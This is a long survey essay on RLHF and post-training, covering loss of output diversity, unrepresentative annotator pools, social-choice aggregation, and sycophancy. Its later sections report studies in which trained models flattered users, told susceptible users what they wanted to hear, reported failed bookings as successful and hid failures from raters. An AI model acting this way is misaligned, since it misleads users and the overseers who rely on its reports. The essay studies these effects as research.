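Before preference training, most models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on the Alpaca dataset of instructions and answers, without preference labels. They measured how much wording a model's answers to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised the overlap for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 11 to 23 on stories and from 13 to 45 on short instructions. Overlap rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and the exception involved a model that had already been through other training.

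Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the similarity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the examples and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. They designed a training loss that gives rarer patterns more weight and discourages overconfidence. With this loss, the Mistral model's overlap on stories was only 13. An AI judge rated the stories' quality 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the narrowing was therefore avoidable with little loss of quality.

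In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through successive stages of post-training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each change in diversity as a share of the pretrained model's.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
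|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider mix. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% loss of diversity combines the earlier collapse with a partial recovery. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but was much less reliable, solving 50 to 61% of problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 93% for Think.

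Some of the variety lost in training was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the decline in variety remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Creative writing can't be checked for correctness in this way. The trained models' stories were far more alike than the pretrained model's, yet an AI judge chose them in more than 97% of comparisons.

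A different measure also suggests that fine-tuning makes answers more alike. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how surprising stories from two model families were to a pretrained model from the other family. After fine-tuning, surprise per token was 9% lower for one family and 25% lower for the other. DPO did not lower it further, though a strong reward for familiar text might have. However, the stories became less surprising to each family's own fully trained model after DPO, so that stage still changed the writing. Predictability is only a rough guide to mode collapse, since two predictable stories can have different plots.

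### Fine-tuning can also make answers more varied

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model both what its examples contain and how varied they are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question and demographic group, they measured how often two of a model's answers matched and compared this with how often two people's answers did. Before fine-tuning, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey.

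Fine-tuning on too few examples could increase repetition. The fourth model began close to the human rate, but early in fine-tuning it typically repeated itself 2.2 times as often as people did on one survey, before the rate fell. On programming problems, two models initially gave more varied solutions than human programmers, and two gave less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level of variety.

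Errors can make a model's answers either more or less alike than people's. If people split 80 to 20 between two answers, two random people agree 68% of the time. A model that splits 90 to 10 gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, while one that splits 70 to 30 does so 58% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's rate of matching answers and the human rate is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most ten percentage points.

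Springer and colleagues found that adding fine-tuning examples made stories less varied, which seems to contradict the survey results. This is probably because their examples covered a narrow range, so imitating them more closely made the model's output narrower too. The surveys supplied many people's answers to each question, whereas a typical instruction dataset has one answer per prompt, often written by another model.

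### What would separate the causes?

A training stage can push strongly towards familiar answers yet remove little diversity if earlier stages have already removed most of it. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's split between two equally good jokes from 60/40 to 80/20. Typicality bias with an exponent of 2 then shifts it to 94/6, a change of 14 points. If fine-tuning had already reached 99/1, the same bias could add at most one point. The small loss at the DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think may therefore mean only that little diversity was left to lose.

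Human preferences can also enter through fine-tuning. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 had already been through preference training, so their examples may have carried over a bias towards familiar text. Olmo 3's DPO stage, however, used pairs that came from models rather than human annotators, so a loss of diversity at that stage is weak evidence about people's typicality bias.

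In controlled experiments, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all made the favoured side increasingly dominant, even on topics the training had not covered. With enough training, the models also became worse at giving the other side when told to, which suggests that prompts such as verbalized sampling are limited in what they can recover. One-sided data can evidently cause collapse under any of the three methods, but the experiments do not show how one-sided ordinary training data is.

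To estimate how much each cause contributes, researchers could train several copies of the same pretrained model. Some copies would learn from one example answer per prompt and others from many people's answers. Within each group, some copies would then train on human preference labels as collected, and the rest on labels rebalanced so that the more predictable of two equally good answers won half the time. If narrow examples are the main cause, the copies trained on many answers per prompt should stay varied with either set of labels. If typicality bias is the main cause, rebalancing the labels should preserve most of the variety. Researchers would have to compare models of equal quality, because a model could also appear more varied by making more mistakes.

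The same runs could test the formula. Across pairs of equally good answers, plotting the log-odds after preference training against the log-odds before it should give a line with slope 1 + α/τ. Lowering τ should make the line steeper with the original labels but leave the slope near 1 with the rebalanced ones.

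## What happens when some people's preferences are over-represented?

Typicality bias favours the more familiar of two answers that people otherwise value equally. Training can also favour the preferences of the people who supplied the most labels, and an uneven mix of prompts and answers can skew it further.

### Who does the labelling

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's annotators for agreement with its researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75%. A candidate who agreed with the researchers on every clear case but disagreed on a contested 30% would score only 70%, so a screen like this turns away people who disagree after careful thought as well as those who do sloppy work.

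Recruiting more widely is hard. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the set of rated conversations described earlier, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific. Outside Britain and the United States, most of Prolific's workers live in Europe or North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas. Their pool still skewed White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. About 600 participants, or around 40%, belonged to samples matched to the censuses of Britain and the United States, which together have about 5% of the world's population.

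A narrow pool of raters probably distorts labels about values more than labels about facts. Survey participants rated the importance of different qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Ratings for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied more, with a standard deviation of 26. This is only indirect evidence, because what participants called important in the survey correlated weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer.

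### What they label

People's backgrounds also affect what they ask. Kirk and colleagues let participants choose their own subjects and sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. Some groups raised certain topics significantly more often, although every topic drew people from varied backgrounds. A developer could recruit a representative pool of annotators and still show them prompts written mostly by one kind of customer. The reward model would have to extrapolate to the missing topics, and reweighting the annotators would not supply the missing labels.

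Some answers can be over-represented too, because developers usually generate them with a language model, which may produce ten versions of one answer and only one of another. How much this matters depends on how the reward model combines people's choices.

### How a faithful reward can erase a minority

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a question of values and 40% prefer answer B. If the raters are representative and make no mistakes, the Bradley-Terry model gives A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the base policy gives A and B equally often, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/τ). At τ = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the population. At τ = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the 40% of people who prefer B get their answer less than 2% of the time.

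The table shows what happens as supporters of B supply more of the labels, while opinion in the population stays at 60/40.

| Labels favouring A | Reward advantage of A | Policy's share of A, τ = 1 | Policy's share of A, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 45% | 12% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 40% | 2% |

When the mix of labellers shifts by 15 percentage points, the policy goes from almost always giving the majority's answer to giving it about one time in eight. Better reward modelling can't prevent this, because the reward model already matches the labels exactly.

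Some developers discard minority preferences even earlier. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training. A 60/40 split then gets the same label as a unanimous vote, so the reward model can't distinguish contested pairs from obvious ones.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

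With more than two answers, even the majority's favourite can lose, as it did in Xing's example. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. The paper proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

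The reason is visible in the condition that the best-fitting reward must satisfy for every answer a:

average over b of P(a preferred to b) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is the Borda count. The right side increases with r(a), so answers with higher Borda counts must have higher rewards. This assumes unlimited labels and a model free to score each answer separately. Real reward models must score all answers with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

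Suppose three groups of annotators rank three answers: 35% of annotators rank them A, B, C; 25% rank them A, C, B; and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count (here, its average win rate) is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C 75% of the time, so its Borda count is 57.5%, and A ranks first.

If a reworded copy of C is added, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B's average win rate rises to 63.3% because B has an extra weak opponent. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of annotators still like A best. This breaks majority consistency, the condition set out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) that an answer ranked first by most people must come first overall.

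One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many near-copies. In the example, counting the two versions of C as half an answer each would put A first again. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this kind of weighting keeps the rewards stable when near-copies are added. The developer still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies, and a small change in wording can matter a great deal in an answer about politics or religion.

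The Borda count also rewards strategic labelling, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 35% who rank B second pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win again. An organised group of annotators could therefore gain influence by misreporting its preferences.

### When the minority has more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is American financial aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention it less, which slightly helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money.

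Comparisons can't solve this. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the advice and 20% gain 20, so the average user gains 3.2. If the 20% gain only 2 units, the average user loses 0.4. The labels are the same in both cases, 80 to 20 against the advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, however many it has. They also show that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches that order when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer.

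Giving little weight to extreme preferences also has advantages, because it stops a small group with strong dislikes from dictating what everyone else sees. The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, though critics say this leads it to favour bland ones too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A cautious version ranks answers by a score near the bottom of their range. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model was given no information about which was which. Using jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model, they measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

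| Training labels and scoring | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score nearly halved the single-score model's failures but was two points less accurate. Using the average of the range increased failures. A cautious score is useful for avoiding harmful answers, because developers want to avoid an answer if any sensible standard rejects it. It would not help with the Pell Grant advice, because most users like that advice less and a cautious score penalises answers that divide people.

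### Matching the split instead of maximising the reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority answers "preference collapse". They show that, even with a perfect reward, ordinary RLHF generally reproduces a split in opinion only if τ = 1 and the base policy gives both answers equal probability. If the base policy gives B 80% of the time, training at τ = 1 on the 60/40 reward produces a model that gives A 27% of the time. The researchers found that real base policies are usually far from even. When the base model generated two answers to a prompt, it often assigned one a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

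Their alternative, preference matching, drops the comparison with the base policy and rewards variety directly. The policy maximises

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

and the solution is π(y | x) proportional to exp(r(x, y)). For two answers with a reward difference of 0.405, this gives 60/40 whatever the base policy was.

Applied without modification, the method also gives probability to nonsense, because there are far more meaningless strings of words than sensible answers and the reward model was never trained to reject them. One small model produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF (perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and natural text scores low). Xiao and colleagues therefore apply preference matching only to answers to which the base policy gives a reasonably high probability, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

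This version reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). But for Llama, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The answers probably got longer because the variety term grows with every extra token. The experiments measured agreement with a reward model rather than with people, so they do not show that any minority was better served.

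Near-copies cause trouble here too. If there is one way to phrase A and ten equally good ways to phrase B, a policy proportional to exp(r) gives A only 13% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer it to any version of B. To match opinion, the developer would have to group answers by meaning. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match opinion only on questions with no single correct answer. For example, a chatbot shouldn't repeat a medical myth to 40% of patients because 40% of annotators believe it.

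### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin with a similar criticism of single rewards. They prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers train on one reward instead of the group's own. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different tastes, varied the groups' sizes, and measured how well one reward model predicted each group's choices.

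| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one imbalance, the model was already no better than guessing for the minority. Increasing the imbalance to ten to one lowered its performance for them by less than seven more points, so a developer can't assume that a moderate imbalance is harmless.

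The method learns a separate reward model for each group without data on who belongs to which group. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. In the simulations, it sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. The policy then trains at each step on the reward of whichever group is worst off.

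On the same pair of tastes, the resulting policy beat the untrained model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward from ten-to-one data did so 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. The majority lost nothing, which is encouraging, but GPT-4 judged the results, and on only 50 test prompts. Some of the disagreements were also easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, so one review could satisfy both groups.

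The rule of helping the worst-off group is harder to defend when no answer pleases everyone. If each group values its own answer at 1 and the other at 0, the rule gives each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60/40 or 99/1. The result also depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards changes none of its predicted preferences, because those depend only on the differences between rewards. But the minority is then never worse off than the majority, so the rule gives the majority's answer every time. To use the method fairly, a developer needs some independent way to compare how much different groups gain and lose.

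### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Halpern and colleagues survey recent attempts to apply it to RLHF. One is Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no reward model and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. When preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy gives each answer some of the time instead of arbitrarily favouring one.

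Nash learning also limits how far a policy can fall short of the best possible average benefit. Let η measure how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in how much they value two answers. When η is large, a policy that simply maximises a Bradley-Terry reward can fall short by a factor of at least about η. For Nash learning the worst case is about η/2, and no method can guarantee better from one anonymous comparison per annotator. But these bounds apply to the average over everyone, so they don't protect every group. In the 60/40 case, Nash learning without a KL penalty still gives A every time.

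Asking each annotator more than one question may help minorities more than a new voting rule would. If a population splits evenly on a single comparison, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly want one answer and half the other. A second comparison on the same issue can distinguish these cases, because indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time and people with firm views will not. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, which lets a developer choose any rule for balancing them. The developer has to record which labels came from the same person, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that datasets often lack this information, even though finding the policy with the highest average reward may require it.

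### Reweight, separate, personalise or set a standard?

The simplest correction for an unbalanced pool is to reweight the labels to match each group's share of the population. This would prevent the reversal in the 60/40 example, but the minority would then get 2% of the answers at τ = 0.1, because the reward would again reflect a 60/40 split. Reweighting also wastes data. If a group makes up 40% of the population but supplies 5% of the labels, each of its labels must count eight times, and 1,000 labels then carry about as much information as 280 from a balanced pool. Recruiting more people from the group is better if the budget allows.

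Separate rewards keep disagreements visible, so a developer can have the chatbot present more than one view, look for a statement that most people accept, let users choose, or vary its answer from one conversation to the next. Before building separate rewards, though, developers need to know that the disagreements are real. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if annotators merely interpret "helpful" differently, developers should clarify the instructions instead.

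Personalisation is the most far-reaching remedy, but the best test of it had disappointing results. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was fine-tuned on each person's own earlier ratings, and the second on everybody's ratings pooled together. The third was given a description of the user in its prompt, and the fourth was the ordinary Llama model underlying the others. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one did only marginally better than the pooled one.

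A varied pool may therefore provide most of the benefit without any profile of the user. The pooled model could also detect differences between people from the kinds of prompts they write. But personalisation may be able to help more than it did in this test, since each participant had supplied only about 46 ratings and tastes can change in two years. Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user, and people rewarded both behaviours in the short term. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to one person could reinforce what that person already thinks.

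Even accurate personal rewards may not serve everyone equally. In experiments with simulated robots, *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that some users' rewards were much harder to optimise than others', so those users got worse results from the same training. Nobody has shown this for language models.

The opposite approach is to write down a standard and treat departures from it as errors. Coyne calls this the extension model, because annotators extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. Under this model, the developer has no reason to want a representative pool of annotators, and rejecting people who disagree is ordinary quality control. This approach makes the developer clearly responsible for the result. But a written rule about, say, balanced political answers can make the developer's opinion look like a fact that annotators get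 right or wrong.

Coyne contrasts this with two other roles. In the first, annotators provide evidence. Expertise matters if the evidence is about facts, but if it is about what a community thinks, the annotators should resemble that community. In the second, annotators have authority, like a small legislature, so they should be a random or representative sample and the developer should not overrule them. A company that screens annotators for agreement and then presents the model as reflecting public values mixes incompatible roles and shifts responsibility onto people who never had a real say.

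Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and choosing a role for human feedback in each, which seems more defensible than any single method. For an answer about abortion law, lawyers could check its account of the statutes against a written standard, a representative sample could judge whether the answer is fair, and users could set the tone for themselves. This would cost more than only asking which answer is better, though the *Safe RLHF* figures suggest that separate questions also produce more consistent labels.

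Someone still has to decide how much each group's views count and what to restrict. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that representing different views does not settle how to weigh them, and that a safety rule can suppress some groups' views more than others'. It recommends that researchers report what they have restricted, who chose the restriction, and whether it affects groups unequally.

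## What do models learn when a wrong answer pleases or convinces the rater?

People can agree on what makes a good answer and still reward a bad one, because it pleased them or because they couldn't see what was wrong with it. Both paid annotators and users who rate answers as they go can do this. Users' ratings are free and come from the people the product is for, so developers have good reason to train on them. OpenAI used such ratings to train an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days.

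### The GPT-4o update

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

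The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The combined model did well on most offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the model because users seemed to like it, and later described this as the wrong call.

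The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a measure of success. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, their ratings both teach the model to flatter and improve its test results.

OpenAI has first-hand knowledge of these events and decisions, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's shorter, earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed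 one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs signal is unknown.

Changes to the reward that each look harmless could together favour flattery. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.30 less than a frank one under the old reward, and each of three changes adds 0.12 to the flattering answer's score. The frank answer stays 0.18 ahead after any one change and 0.06 ahead after any two, but all three put the flattering answer 0.06 ahead. Optimisation can then enlarge that lead, as it can any other small bias in the reward.

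Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the overoptimisation measurements described earlier, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer, as always happens with thumbs ratings. Schulman's view matches the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues. But the GPT-4o update changed too many things at once to test either Lambert's explanation or Schulman's.

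OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. In its first statement, it said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

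### Sycophancy tests since then

The *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, reports significantly reduced sycophancy, with figures quoted in the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

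The first method also shows a drop of about 64%, so the two agree fairly well. But these are OpenAI's own measurements, and a percentage drop doesn't show how common sycophancy still is. The commentary describes the improvement as welcome but raises the concern that training against obvious flattery will eventually teach models a subtler kind.

OpenAI has also broadened its tests beyond flattery. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on new sets of test conversations, including one on emotional reliance. Language models grade the replies, so the results depend on how well those models detect the problem being tested.

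### Training on simulated users

Outside researchers can't rerun the GPT-4o update, but they can train smaller models on user ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users. The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses single good or bad ratings instead of comparisons, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

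The experiments covered four settings in which users might reward a harmful answer. In the first, users wanted encouragement for a destructive habit, such as drug use. In the second, they asked the model to make a booking, which failed without their knowledge, and gave low ratings when the model mentioned the error. In the third, they were undecided about doing something risky. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. The model learned the harmful behaviour in every setting, often within a few rounds. It encouraged destructive habits, reported failed bookings as successful, played down risks and agreed with extreme opinions. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

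The simulated users had rewarded these answers, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to give them. A test in which only some users rewarded them is more informative. In the setting about destructive habits, the researchers reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%, and the model still learned to encourage those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It used background details in the conversation to tell the two groups apart, even when those details did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

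In the exact solution for the best policy, the mix of answers is optimized separately for each prompt, and the prompt includes the user's background. This is why a small minority of susceptible users is enough to affect what the model learns. Suppose encouragement scores one point higher than good advice with 2% of users and one point lower with everyone else. On average, encouragement scores 0.96 points lower, so a policy that couldn't tell users apart would learn to avoid it. But if the policy can identify the 2%, it scores higher by encouraging them and advising everyone else. Having fewer susceptible users may slow the learning, but it doesn't change which policy scores best.

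A model that misbehaves only with susceptible users is hard to catch. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model. Reading random conversations is also unreliable, since at that rate a reviewer who reads 50 has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

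The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix in safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. The second was to have another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before they were used for training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking at all, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

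None of this measures how often real users would reward such answers. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the researchers designed the ratings to be exploitable. They think it is enough for their argument that a small minority of real users might rate answers this way.

Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues cite Anthropic's early annotators as an exception, because their own messages to the model could reveal something about them.

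### Wrong answers that raters accept as right

Users in the booking setting rewarded false reports because they could not see the failure. Annotators are in a similar position when an answer is too long or too technical to check in the time they have. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers to test whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch.

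One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two options and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. The researchers rewarded it for passing each problem's two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

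The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge a program, and they did not know whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers they accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after | Evaluators who got worse |
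|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both times, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. After RLHF, however, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported, and faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

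When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness instead, accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often. This suggests the problem came from the flawed reward rather than the training algorithm.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the design made this outcome nearly inevitable for the passage questions. They inspected the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy was given only the opening of each passage, which, according to GPT-4o, lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The policy therefore had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

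Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer base model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But it did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was probably not the only reason for the original result.

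Their criticism has limits too. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the specific reward model or the programming experiment. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short, but in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect.

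In that version, the original researchers reply that they withheld the passage from the specific reward model to imitate annotators who have no time to check long documents, and that many developers cut off long texts to save computing power. Annotators do judge answers about documents they haven't read, but a competent developer would normally give the policy the document it is asked about. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of what happens when the reward can't distinguish true answers from convincing ones, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

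### Raters who see only part of what happened

An AI system that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF under this condition in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then compares observations by the value they expect the work behind each to have, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model. A standard reward model trained on these comparisons learns how valuable the work appears to the rater, and the policy learns to maximise that apparent value.

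Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A report that shows a failure has an apparent value of −1. If the report doesn't mention the outcome, and the rater thinks there is a 70% chance that the task succeeded, its apparent value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The vague report scores 1.4 more than the honest one for the same failed task. The rater's estimate is sensible if 70% of the tasks with such reports did succeed, but the policy can still learn to leave out the outcome when a task has failed.

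Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF can go wrong in two ways. For any policy,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, π*, the worse policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value. The rater must therefore overestimate its value more than that of π*, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which a policy sacrifices real value to make its work look good. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing the past week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

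A more suspicious rater might not solve the problem. If the rater assumes that silence means failure, training rewards the policy less for hiding failures but more for producing long, unwanted evidence of success. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation. It also assumes that raters choose consistently with their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

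They then ask whether a developer could correct the reward by working out what the rater saw and believed. Sometimes this is impossible, even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs and unlimited labels. Suppose two outcomes look identical to the rater, who considers them equally likely. The developer can learn only their average value from the labels. If that average is 1, both outcomes might be worth 1, or one might be worth 5 and the other −3, and the developer would need to know which to train a policy that can choose between them. Sometimes the developer can find out from other situations, where the rater can see the same events.

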